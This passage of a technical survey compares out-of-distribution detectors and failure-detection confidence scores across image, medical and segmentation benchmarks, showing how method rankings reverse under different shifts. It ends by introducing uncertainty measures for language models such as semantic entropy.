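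Tuning can also reverse the ranking. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and SVHN as OOD, Mahalanobis leads ODIN by 88.1% to 81.2% at the fixed settings. When both methods can use OOD samples to choose their settings, ODIN leads by 96.2% to 94.3%.

### Why neither family can win everywhere

Tajwar and colleagues also built two toy datasets in the plane, each with two familiar classes that a straight line separates perfectly. The MSP comes from a linear classifier, so it depends only on how far a point is from that line. The distance score is the negative distance to the nearest training point.

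| | Clusters | Rings |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | Cluster at (−10, −10) | Ring around (−5, −5), plus six outliers near (−0.8, −0.8) |
| Class 2 | Cluster at (−2, −2) | Ring around (8, 8) |
| OOD points | Cluster at (6.5, 6.5) | Cluster at (0, 0) |
| OOD AUROC of MSP | 0% | 100% |
| OOD AUROC of distance | 100% | 32.5% |

In the cluster dataset, a line halfway between the classes passes through (−6, −6), about 5.7 units from each class center. The OOD cluster is about 17.7 units from the line, on the side of class 2. The classifier is more confident about every OOD point than about any familiar one, so the MSP gets every comparison wrong. The distance score gets every comparison right because the OOD points are about 12 units from the nearest class center.

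In the ring dataset, the OOD points lie between the outliers and the line, closer to the line than any familiar point, so they have the lowest MSP. But they are only about 1.1 units from the outliers. The rings have a radius of 2.5, and the class 1 ring has nine points, so neighbors on it are 1.7 units apart. Half of the familiar points are held out for testing, so a test point on that ring is at least 1.7 units from the nearest training point and looks less familiar than the OOD points do.

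The 32.5% applies only to the distance to the nearest point. If the score is instead the average distance to each class, as in POD, the outliers matter less and the AUROC is 100%. But averaging doesn't always win. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the data, it scores 76.2% against 71.0% for the nearest-point distance when SVHN is OOD, but 77.4% against 80.7% when LSUN is.

The order can reverse even if the training data and classifier stay the same. If the OOD cluster in the ring dataset moved from (0, 0) to (20, 20), it would be farther from the line than any familiar point and far from all the training data. The MSP would drop to 0% and the distance score would rise to 100%.

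A short calculation shows how general this is. For a score g, let a(x) be the share of familiar inputs that have a higher score than input x, with ties counting half. The OOD AUROC on a dataset Q is then the average of a(x) over Q, and the gap between methods A and B is

AUROC_A(Q) − AUROC_B(Q) = average over x in Q of [a_A(x) − a_B(x)]

If Q is the familiar distribution, both AUROCs are 0.5 and the gap is zero. So unless A and B rank familiar inputs identically, the bracket must be positive for some inputs and negative for others. A does better on OOD datasets that resemble the first group, and B does better on those that resemble the second. Real OOD datasets may mostly resemble one group, but the methods don't guarantee this.

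### Larger leaderboards

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods under common rules and found that none was best on every benchmark. The four main benchmarks use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K as familiar data. They tuned the methods on OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test data.

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues tested 24 methods on medical images. Their classifiers recognize dividing cells in tissue slides, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The table gives OOD AUROC (in percent) on near-OOD data for some of the methods both groups tested. The medical column is the average over the three tasks.

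| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 90.6 | 81.6 | 71.1 | 71.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 82.6 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 80.7 |
| MSP | 88.0 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 53.2 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 84.2 | 61.9 | 55.4 | 78.6 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 82.4 | 78.2 | 57.6 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 60.4 | 54.3 | 49.7 | 96.1 |

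Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the overall mean of the training features, so variation common to all classes counts less. ViM combines the energy score with the size of the features in directions where the training data vary little. ASH sets the smaller activations in a late layer to zero before computing an energy score.

Nineteen methods that need no retraining have results on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. Nearest neighbors ranks first on CIFAR-10 but 15th on ImageNet-1K, while ASH rises from 16th to first. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.19, meaning that 102 pairs of methods keep their order and 69 swap. Between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, which share their out-of-distribution datasets, tau is 0.68. Both comparisons switch from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50, so the change of network alone can't explain why tau is so much lower in the first.

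The order also changes when the network and the familiar data stay fixed. On ImageNet-1K, ViM ranks 14th of the 19 on near-OOD images and third on far-OOD images, while MSP falls from seventh to 15th. These reversals occur within one study under one set of rules, so inconsistent evaluation doesn't explain them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it is part of the reason no method wins everywhere, and it may explain disagreements between older papers.

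The ranking changes most for the Mahalanobis score that combines distances from all layers of the network. It ranks last of 19 methods on ImageNet-1K, where it does no better than chance, and first of 24 on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its medical results may be misleading. Early layers encode edges and colors, which change with the scanner or the staining of a slide. The score detected unfamiliar tissue almost perfectly when the species, cell type, scanner and institution all differed from the training data, but did much worse when only the cell type differed, so it may be better at detecting a new scanner than a new disease.

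Tuning may also have helped the method. It learns how much weight to give each layer from a mix of familiar and OOD examples, and Gutbrod and colleagues drew their validation images from the same near-OOD datasets as their test images.

Logit-based methods did badly on the medical images, sometimes for the same reason as the MSP in the cluster dataset. In the surgery videos, the classifier gave its "grasper" predictions an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments absent from its training data. The features of these new instruments lay mostly near those of the grasper class. The logit-based methods had an average AUROC of 34% at detecting the new instruments, so reversing their scores would have worked better.

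Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based methods do better here because medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may make the features of familiar images more compact. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for why, in the surgery task, ViM beats ODIN by 81% to 42% on near-OOD images but loses by 55% to 72% on far-OOD images.

### OOD images from inside ImageNet

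A detector can pass an ordinary benchmark by detecting that the OOD images come from a different source. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) reduces this problem by taking OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabeled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Some of these show things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a cloudy sky originally labeled "wool" and a tayra labeled as a weasel.

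Two annotators judged each image using a description by GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label and lists of similar or often confused classes. A third joined when they disagreed. They accepted an image as OOD only if they could name what it showed and no ImageNet class was visible anywhere in it. This left 655 images of 522 different things. Another 962 images showed an ImageNet class, and the annotators could not decide on the remaining 980.

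Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 for four of the networks. FPR95 is the percentage of OOD images that a detector accepts as in-distribution, so lower is better.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 | 78.0 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 93.0 |
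| Relative Mahalanobis, normalized | 80.2 | 69.2 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| ReAct | 96.9 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 71.1 |
| ASH | 86.4 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 94.2 |
| DICE | 88.4 | 94.4 | 84.7 | 88.1 |

Every detector accepts most of these OOD images; the lowest rate for any of the 168 combinations is 64.4%. Some version of the Mahalanobis score is best on six of the eight networks and within 2.3 points of the best on the other two. The version matters a great deal, since on DINOv3-7B the plain score accepts 93% of the OOD images, while the relative score with feature vectors rescaled to length one accepts 64%.

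Methods that reshape activations or weights perform worst as a group, mostly because of ASH and DICE. DICE keeps only the most important weights in the last layer. ReAct, which caps large activations, and SCALE, which rescales them, come close to the leaders on several networks.

Rozumnyi and colleagues do not explain this order. One likely reason is that researchers designed many reshaping methods for older convolutional networks, while *Fi-ImageNet-1k* includes several transformers. Zhang and colleagues had already found that ASH and ReAct get much worse on vision transformers, while relative Mahalanobis suits transformers better. The relative and normalized versions may also lead because they remove variation in the features that has little to do with class.

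Neither reason explains the ResNet-50 results. ASH and ReAct were the two best methods on near-OOD images with a ResNet-50 in *OpenOOD v1.5*, but here ASH is slightly worse than the MSP and ReAct is the worst of all 21 detectors. Both the images and the network's training recipe are different, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

The leading positions are also uncertain. With 655 OOD images, a rate near 65% has a sampling error of about 1.9 points, and seven detectors lie within two points of each other on EVA02-L. The overall order is more certain. Rozumnyi and colleagues repeatedly drew 655 images from each of 14 other OOD datasets and ranked the detectors on EVA02-L. These rankings closely matched the ranking on the full dataset, with average Spearman correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, where 1 means identical order.

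### Cleaning the older datasets

Some of the "OOD" images in older benchmarks show ImageNet classes. For NINCO, a 2023 benchmark, 400 images were sampled from each of 11 popular OOD datasets, and every image containing an ImageNet object was removed. This eliminated more than half of the sampled images in three of the datasets. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the full datasets with these cleaned samples, using EVA02-L and the best of the 21 detectors for each.

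The average FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. For Species it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%, but for a set of plant photographs it fell only from 1.2% to 0.5%. Much of the apparent error on some older benchmarks came from counting it as a mistake when detectors correctly accepted familiar objects.

Mislabeled images can also change the ranking. If a share c of the OOD images is really familiar, the measured rate is

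measured FPR95 = (1 − c) · f + c · r

where f is the share of true OOD images that the detector accepts and r is the share of mislabeled ones that it accepts. Suppose c is 30%. Detector A accepts 10% of the true OOD images and 80% of the mislabeled ones, for a measured rate of 31%. Detector B accepts 15% and 60%, for a measured rate of 28.5%. B ranks higher even though A is better at accepting familiar objects and at rejecting OOD ones.

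Cleaning changed the best detector on 7 of the 11 datasets, but the cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images. In the smallest sample, the best detector's rate of 7.3% corresponds to 11 images, so a difference of a few images could change which detector is best. The drop in error rates is much better established than the changes in the best detector.

### Are the detectors answering the wrong question?

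Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores computed from the same classifier cannot solve the problem, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an OOD AUROC of 0.54.

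Even if the features do differ, detection depends on which differences the detector uses. Li and colleagues reduced the features of ImageNet networks to the combinations that best separated one OOD dataset from ImageNet. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average, but the combinations that helped most with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. The best choice of features therefore depends on the OOD data, which the operator doesn't have.

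Scores based on logits work poorly on familiar images that are hard to classify, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with OOD images, the AUROC was about 0.6. Conversely, the networks were as confident about striped textures as about familiar images.

Li and colleagues anticipate several replies:

- **Combine features and logits.** Combinations such as ViM help on some models and datasets but do not consistently beat the simpler scores. *CORE* (2026) proposes another combination, on the grounds that logits miss everything in the features that the classifier does not use.
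- **Train the network to be unsure about sample outliers.** This improved detection on most new-class benchmarks, but not on MNIST digits, which look unlike the outliers used in training. It also cut accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%.
- **Use ensembles or Bayesian methods.** Their epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though OOD inputs remain just as possible.
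- **Use larger models.** Detection improves with scale, but only slowly on difficult OOD images. The largest model they tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% of what they call irreducible error.

"Irreducible" is too strong a word. They estimated this error by training a linear classifier on the last-layer features of both familiar and OOD images and measuring how far it fell short of perfect separation. A nonlinear classifier, or one with access to earlier layers, might do better.

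Another reply is to model the familiar data directly and flag inputs with low probability density. Li and colleagues answer with a one-dimensional example in which familiar and OOD data follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their closeness to 0, which gives an OOD AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model with its mean far below zero ranks smaller numbers as more familiar and reaches 0.92. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the perfect model would still get 0.86, but the wrong one would get 0.08. Detection depends on the ratio of an input's density under the OOD distribution to its density under the familiar one, and a model of the familiar data estimates only the denominator.

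Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues support this part of the argument but suggest that the features of modern networks are less of an obstacle. They used models that match images to text, and scored each image by how much of its similarity went to ImageNet's class names rather than to a list of other names. With a general list drawn from a dictionary database, the average FPR95 on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* was 74.6%. A list of close lookalikes for each ImageNet class, written by GPT-5.4, lowered it to 58.6%. With the correct names of the OOD objects, it was 13.8%. The models could mostly tell OOD images from ImageNet ones when given the right names, but no operator would have that list.

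The ranking of the two practical lists reverses on other data. On the plant photographs, the dictionary list had an FPR95 of 1.2%, compared with 40.4% for the lookalike list. Each list works best on the kind of OOD image it describes. The dictionary list contains names chosen to be far from every ImageNet class, while the lookalike list covers only things just outside those classes.

### Could a better benchmark settle the order?

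Better benchmarks can remove some ranking reversals. Correcting the labels avoids penalizing detectors for accepting familiar objects that were mislabeled as OOD. Larger samples make detectors less likely to swap ranks by chance, and tuning on separate data prevents methods from gaining an advantage by seeing the test distribution. Drawing familiar and OOD images from the same source makes it harder for a detector to win by detecting a change of camera.

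They cannot remove reversals that come from real differences between OOD datasets. Pooling many datasets produces a single ranking, but the pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs on each dataset, weighted by dataset size, so adding more plant photographs or more lookalikes could change which detector wins.

Benchmarks also differ in which images a detector should flag. In one test, Zhang and colleagues counted blurred or restyled images of known classes as in-distribution, and most methods lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. Gutbrod and colleagues measured how well detectors flag such changes, because a hospital may want to know that its scanner has changed. A score that responds strongly to image quality would do badly on the first test and well on the second, and neither test takes into account whether the classifier was wrong.

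A stable ranking is more plausible for a narrower task, such as finding unfamiliar diseases in scans from one type of scanner. Tajwar and colleagues recommended more specific problem settings for this reason, and the closer agreement between the two ImageNet benchmarks that share OOD datasets is consistent with their advice. However, a ranking for one type of scanner may not apply to another.

An operator who can't narrow the task may prefer a method that is rarely far behind the best one. On near-OOD data, choosing ASH because it led on ImageNet-1K would mean a regret of 15.4 points on CIFAR-10, and choosing nearest neighbors because it led on CIFAR-10 would mean 7.1 points on ImageNet-1K. Relative Mahalanobis doesn't lead on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-200 or ImageNet-1K, but its regret is at most 1.2 points on all three. It does worse in other conditions, with a regret of 9.4 points on ImageNet-1K's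 far-OOD images. On the medical images, it is 16.9 points behind ViM and 32.3 behind the all-layer Mahalanobis score.

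## Does the best confidence score for catching errors stay best as the shift changes?

OOD leaderboards do not show which score best catches a classifier's mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts, a benchmark released in 2022 and published in 2023, to rank scores by how well they catch errors under many kinds of shift. Four research communities had studied this problem under different names, each with its own metrics and baselines. Three of the trained scores in FD-Shifts work in similar ways, but nobody had compared them.

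### The design of FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets. Three contain small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN). The others are BREEDS, iWildCam (wild animals photographed by automatic cameras) and CAMELYON (tissue samples that may contain cancer).

Six of the 23 test conditions use images like those in the training data. Another six are covariate shifts: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 15 kinds of corruption at five intensities, animals in new places, tissue from new hospitals, and unseen sub-classes of BREEDS and CIFAR-100. The other eleven are new-class shifts, made by withholding 40% of the classes from training or by mixing in images from another dataset.

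The comparison used two kinds of classifier on each dataset, a convolutional network and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. It covered 12 scores for the convolutional networks and nine for the transformers. Most of these were variants of the MSP, the entropy and the maximum logit, with or without Monte Carlo dropout (50 passes per image). The scores for the convolutional networks also included three kinds of trained score, one of them ConfidNet. The Mahalanobis score was used only with the transformers.

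The measure is AURC, which depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the order of the scores. If a method changes the training and this adds errors, those errors therefore count against it. In the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out the classifier's errors on familiar images, so the score only had to rank the new images below the correctly classified ones. For three of the transformer's scores, the table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, which is the number of errors per 1,000 accepted outputs, averaged over all coverages.

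| Training data | Test condition | MSP | Dropout-averaged MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | Familiar | 1.89 | 1.54 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS | Unseen sub-classes | 105 | 108 | 159 |
| CAMELYON | Familiar hospitals | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| CAMELYON | New hospitals | 62.5 | 304 | 95.1 |
| iWildCam | Familiar places | 86.1 | 113 | 188 |
| iWildCam | New places | 70.6 | 145 | 170 |
| CIFAR-10 | Familiar | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.48 |
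| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted | 9.77 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| SVHN | Familiar | 4.02 | 3.70 | 5.21 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 added | 52.7 | 52.4 | 48.8 |

The dropout-averaged MSP ranks first on familiar data in four of these five datasets, but the plain MSP ranks first under every covariate shift in the table. The Mahalanobis score ranks last on all the familiar data.

The SVHN reversal from the first section comes from how the two scores rank the images, because the classifiers behind the MSP and the Mahalanobis score were equally accurate. On familiar house numbers, the failure AUROC was 90.2% for the MSP and 86.4% for the Mahalanobis score. With CIFAR-10 added, it rose to 98.1% for the MSP and 99.3% for the Mahalanobis score. This pattern fits the weakness of distance scores on familiar images near the border between two classes.

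The reversal was even sharper for the convolutional networks. DeVries and Taylor's score, from a confidence output trained along with the classifier, ranked first of 12 on familiar CIFAR-10 images, last on corrupted ones and first again when SVHN images were added. It won on the familiar images by only 0.01 errors per 1,000, so its fall to last place is more informative than that win.

### Is it the score or the classifier?

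The largest reversal in the table is on CAMELYON, where dropout averaging nearly halves the AURC on familiar hospitals but makes it almost five times as high on new ones. On the new hospitals, all five dropout-based scores had an AURC between 304 and 350, while the four scores without dropout were between 61 and 95. The results group by network, which suggests that the classifier matters more here than the formula for the score.

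Accuracy figures make it possible to estimate how much more. With a perfect score and a classifier of accuracy a, selective risk is zero up to coverage a and 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c. Averaging over all coverages gives

lowest possible AURC = ∫ₐ¹ (1 − a/c) dc = 1 − a + a ln a

A random order gives an AURC of 1 − a. The last two rows of the table apply these formulas to the average accuracies.

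| CAMELYON, transformer | Plain MSP | Dropout-averaged MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar hospitals | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy, new hospitals | 83.4% | 60.5% |
| Failure AUROC, familiar hospitals | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Failure AUROC, new hospitals | 78.6% | 64.4% |
| AURC × 1,000, new hospitals | 62.5 | 304 |
| The same with a random order | 166 | 395 |
| The same with a perfect order | 15 | 91 |

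The dropout network made so many more mistakes that even a perfect confidence score would have given it an AURC of 91, much worse than the 62.5 the plain network reached with the ordinary MSP.

The ordering also got worse. The plain MSP covers 68% of the distance from a random order to a perfect one, and the dropout-averaged MSP covers 30%. If the dropout network's score had also covered 68%, its AURC would have been about 187, and the classifier would account for about half of the difference between 62.5 and 304. If the plain network had the worse ordering instead, its AURC would rise only to about 121, and the classifier would account for about three quarters of the difference. These figures are rough because they treat averages over several runs as if they came from one.

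Dropout may not be the cause. The dropout network also had a learning rate three times as high as the plain one. Jaeger and colleagues chose these rates by training once at each candidate rate and comparing AURC on 1,000 familiar images. At 99.6% accuracy, those images produce about four errors, which is very little evidence for choosing a rate. With the convolutional networks, where both versions of the MSP came from networks trained with dropout, averaging made little difference on the new hospitals. Accuracy was 73.6% with averaging and 73.9% without it, and AURC was 151 with averaging and 143 without it.

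Chance may also have played a large part. Jaeger and colleagues trained the convolutional networks ten times because CAMELYON results vary so much between training runs, but they trained the transformers only five times and did not report the spread. The small win on familiar hospitals, 0.05 against 0.09, looks especially unreliable. In a separate test of numerical precision, the plain MSP has an AURC of 1.007 on familiar hospitals, and the transformer has an accuracy of 97.95%. The plain MSP's two AURC results therefore differ from each other by far more than the two methods do.

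The CAMELYON results are therefore good evidence that a complete system can perform best on familiar hospitals and fail on new ones, but much weaker evidence that averaging over dropout makes a confidence score worse under shift.

### How the gap to a perfect order grows

Rabanser and Papernot studied the same distance from a perfect order at each coverage c. They showed that it is at most the sum of five terms:

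gap(c) ≤ label noise + model limits + ranking error + sampling error + other causes

Label noise is the uncertainty that remains even for the best possible classifier, for example when experts disagree about an image. Model limits are the extra errors of a classifier too simple for the task. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting outputs other than those the classifier is most likely to get right. Sampling error comes from measuring on a finite test set, and the other causes include incomplete training and distribution shift. A better score for the same classifier mainly reduces ranking error.

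The tests covered CIFAR-10 at three severities of corruption, data from new hospitals in CAMELYON, and artificial two-class data that was sheared, rotated or moved. The gap widened as the shifts became stronger.

Part of this widening follows from the drop in accuracy. By the formulas above, a random order has an AURC that is −a ln a higher than a perfect one, or 4 errors per 1,000 at an accuracy of 99.6% and 151 at 83.4%. The gap between a score of constant quality and a perfect one would therefore grow because there are more errors to catch.

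In FD-Shifts, the failure AUROC also usually fell, although it does not automatically change with the number of errors. For the transformer's plain MSP, it fell from 94.3% to 78.2% on unseen BREEDS sub-classes and from 94.9% to 92.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it rose from 86.5% to 89.0% in new places on iWildCam.

A wider gap leaves more room for one score to beat another, but Rabanser and Papernot did not compare scores under shift, so their experiments do not show which score would benefit.

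### Is the softmax baseline the overall winner?

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beats the simple MSP across a realistic range of failures. The table shows how far this holds for the transformer, using the range of regret, which is the number of extra errors per 1,000 accepted outputs compared with the best of the nine scores in each condition.

| Conditions | MSP | Dropout-averaged MSP | Mahalanobis |
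|---|---|---|---|
| 6 familiar | 0–0.5 | 0–27 | 0.6–102 |
| 6 covariate shifts | 0–1.5 | 3–243 | 6–100 |
| 11 new-class shifts | 2–106 | 1–38 | 0–199 |

Plain MSP is a very strong choice on familiar data and under covariate shift, where it never trails the best score by more than 1.5 errors per 1,000. Under new-class shift, it is never the best, but it trails the best score by more than 33 in only one condition.

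That condition is iWildCam with new species, where the MSP has an AURC of 267 and the dropout-averaged MSP has 163. The scores themselves may explain little of this difference, because the plain MSP has a slightly higher failure AUROC (86.1% against 84.5%). Each run drew its own species to withhold, and new species made up 51% of the evaluated images for the plain network but only 39% for the dropout network, so the dropout network may have had an easier test.

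The conclusion also favors the baseline more than it appears to, because Jaeger and colleagues count either version of the MSP as "the softmax baseline" and use the better result. An operator has to choose one version in advance, and on CAMELYON's new hospitals that choice makes a difference of 242 errors per 1,000.

What counts as the overall winner depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the SVHN classifier spends a share w of its working life receiving CIFAR-10 images as well as house numbers. The MSP is better by 1.19 errors per 1,000 in normal times and worse by 3.9 during the shift, so it has the lower average AURC if

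3.9w < 1.19(1 − w)

or w below about 23%. Nearly half of the conditions in FD-Shifts are new-class shifts, but nothing suggests that a clinic or a wildlife survey would meet them in that proportion.

Some reversals that theory predicts did not appear. Disagreement between dropout passes (epistemic uncertainty) should do relatively well under shift, while the average entropy of the passes (aleatoric uncertainty) should do relatively well on familiar data. With the convolutional networks, average entropy did better than disagreement on familiar data, but also on CAMELYON's new hospitals (151 against 164) and on CIFAR-10 with SVHN added (429 against 453).

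### Medical images

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) applies the same approach to four medical tasks and nine scores, with three training runs each. The table gives AURC times 1,000 for four of the scores. The version of Deep Gamblers shown trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain, but uses the dropout-averaged MSP as its score.

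| Task | Test condition | MSP | Dropout-averaged MSP | Deep Gamblers | DeVries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Familiar | 153 | 149 | 144 | 147 |
| Chest X-rays | Other sources | 231 | 221 | 244 | 235 |
| Cell microscopy | Familiar | 133 | 126 | 74.6 | 129 |
| Cell microscopy | Other batches | 324 | 318 | 332 | 514 |
| Lung nodules | Familiar | 66.9 | 58.0 | 39.7 | 49.9 |
| Lung nodules | Other nodule types | 121 | 115 | 129 | 202 |
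| Skin lesions | Familiar | 5.44 | 5.44 | 6.11 | 8.01 |
| Skin lesions | Other clinics | 7.99 | 7.99 | 7.87 | 8.82 |
| Skin lesions | Other lesion types | 493 | 493 | 501 | 455 |

On the first three tasks, Deep Gamblers performs best on familiar images but worse than both versions of the MSP under the shifts shown. An operator who chose it for its performance on familiar images would have a regret of 23 errors per 1,000 on X-rays from other sources, and 14 per 1,000 on both other microscopy batches and other nodule types. The dropout-averaged MSP is the best of the nine scores under all three shifts, and Bungert and colleagues rate it the best overall.

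The DeVries score ranks first on unfamiliar types of skin lesion, but with 455 errors per 1,000 accepted outputs on a two-class task, the system would be useless in a clinic. The ranking of scores changes here, but the operator would still be right to reject all of them.

Results can also reverse between shifts of the same kind, which the averages in the table don't show. The DeVries score was the best when the skin images came from a new clinic in New York but did poorly when they came from another new clinic in Barcelona. On chest X-rays, dropout made every score worse when the images were darkened and better when they were brightened. A ranking for "new hospitals" or "changes in brightness" may therefore be too coarse to guide the choice of a score.

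### Ensembles and a wider range of datasets

FD-Shifts left out ensembles of separately trained networks, which Rabanser and Papernot found improved the ordering on familiar data. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, tested such ensembles among 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data. They set each gate to a target coverage between 70% and 99% and divided its error rate by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common class.

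An ensemble of ten networks, scored by the average of their MSPs, had the best average rank at every coverage, but its lead was small. At 70% coverage on tasks with more than two classes, its relative error was about 0.117, against 0.127 for the MSP of a single network. At least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it at each coverage. Pugnana and colleagues used one architecture and one training split per dataset, so they did not measure how much retraining the networks would change the ranking.

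In another test, the image classifiers received pictures made of random pixels, all of which a gate should reject. The ensemble accepted 35% of them when scored by average MSP, averaged over the target coverages. It accepted only 22% when scored by entropy, the best result of the 16 methods in this test. But entropy was significantly worse than the leading methods at catching ordinary errors in at least one comparison. The better score for the ensemble therefore depended on whether the gate had to catch mistakes or meaningless images.

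One of the worst methods for catching ordinary errors shows the same contrast. It trains a classifier on half of the data and uses the other half to learn to predict the classifier's loss. On tasks with more than two classes, its relative error was 0.256 at both 99% and 70% coverage, so withholding more outputs did not reduce it. But on one set of microscope images, only this method and one other rejected all the random pictures, and most of the rest accepted nearly all.

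Random pixels are an extreme test that few deployed systems will face. But the ranking also changed without any shift when Pugnana and colleagues fixed a maximum error rate and let the gate accept as many outputs as it could. At the strictest limit, a version of the MSP that sets its threshold by cross-validation accepted 56% of outputs, and the ensemble accepted 48%. The ensemble stayed further below the permitted error rate, though, so a cautious operator might still prefer it.

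### A score that kept its place

The best evidence that one score stays best across shifts comes from segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or a tumor in a scan. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared scores used to decide whether to accept a whole outline. Its six datasets covered brain tumors (two versions), hearts, prostates, lungs with Covid and kidney tumors. Five had shifted test images, with artificial damage, more low-grade tumors, or scans from other scanners or hospitals.

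They measured the quality of an outline by its Dice score, which for two regions A and B is

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Two regions of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels have a Dice score of 160/200, or 0.8. The risk of accepting an outline was one minus its Dice score against the expert's outline.

The best confidence score overall measured how well the outlines drawn by five networks agreed. It is the average Dice over the ten possible pairs, so it compares the outlines with each other instead of with an expert's. It ranked consistently across the datasets, and a version based on dropout passes was close behind. On the kidney and Covid data, the five-network score had an AURC more than 0.1 lower than the common baseline, a single network's average pixel entropy. Accepted outlines therefore had a Dice score more than 0.1 higher, averaged over all coverages.

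The other methods' rankings changed much more. A network trained to predict the Dice score often ranked third but did badly on the prostate and Covid data. The Mahalanobis score came first on most datasets when Zenk and colleagues tested OOD detection, but it was not among the best at catching poor outlines.

The ranking is probably stable partly because agreement estimates almost the same quantity as the risk. The stability does not depend entirely on this match, because the ranking stayed similar when Zenk and colleagues measured risk by the distance between outlines instead of their overlap. Agreement also needs no failed outlines to learn from, whereas the trained scores performed worse on the prostate data, which had only 26 training cases.

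The ensemble's combined outlines are also more accurate on average than a single network's. As on CAMELYON, AURC reflects both how accurate the outlines are and how well the confidence scores order them. But the ensemble's scores also ordered the outlines better than a single network's on every dataset except kidney tumors.

Zenk and colleagues pooled familiar and shifted scans within each dataset, so they tested whether agreement stays best across organs, but not whether it stays best as a given shift gets stronger. In earlier experiments on similar brain tumor data, dropout had done better than ensembles, and Zenk and colleagues could not fully explain the discrepancy. Agreement fails when all the networks make the same mistake. In one kidney scan, the networks agreed in marking tissue outside the kidneys, so the incorrect outline received a high confidence score.

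## Do uncertainty measures for language models keep their order across tasks?

In segmentation, agreement between five networks kept its rank across organs and tumors. With language models, agreement can be measured using only one model, because it can answer the same question several times and give different answers. Alternative measures use the probabilities of the words, the model's judgment of its own answer, or its internal activations. Most of these are measures of uncertainty rather than confidence, so a gate uses them with the sign reversed.

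### How the measures work on one question

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model gives a probability of 0.45 to "Canberra", 0.15 to "It's Canberra" and 0.30 to "Sydney". Its main answer is "Canberra", which it writes as two tokens (word fragments) with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Of five further samples, two are "Canberra", two are "It's Canberra" and one is "Sydney".

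| Measure | Calculation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −ln 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The same per token | 0.80 / 2 | 0.40 |
| Sequence entropy | average of −ln p over the five samples | 1.32 |
| Semantic entropy | −(0.8 ln 0.60 + 0.2 ln 0.30) | 0.65 |
| Number of meanings | Canberra, Sydney | 2 |
| Graph degree | 1 − 17/25 | 0.32 |
| CoCoA | 0.80 × 0.2 | 0.16 |

Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same, usually with a second model that checks whether each answer implies the other. It then adds up the probabilities in each group, which gives 0.60 for Canberra and 0.30 for Sydney. Finally, it weights the logarithm of each total by the group's share of the samples. Sequence entropy counts "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different answers, so about half of its value of 1.32 comes from differences in wording.

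Graph-based measures treat the samples as points and link them by how similar they are in meaning. In this example, the similarity is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise. Each of the four Canberra answers has a total similarity of 4, counting itself, and the Sydney answer has 1, for a sum of 17 out of a possible 25. A related measure uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. With all-or-nothing similarities it counts the distinct meanings, and with partial similarities it gives a smoother count. Eccentricity, a third measure, uses the links to place the answers in a space and measures how spread out they are.

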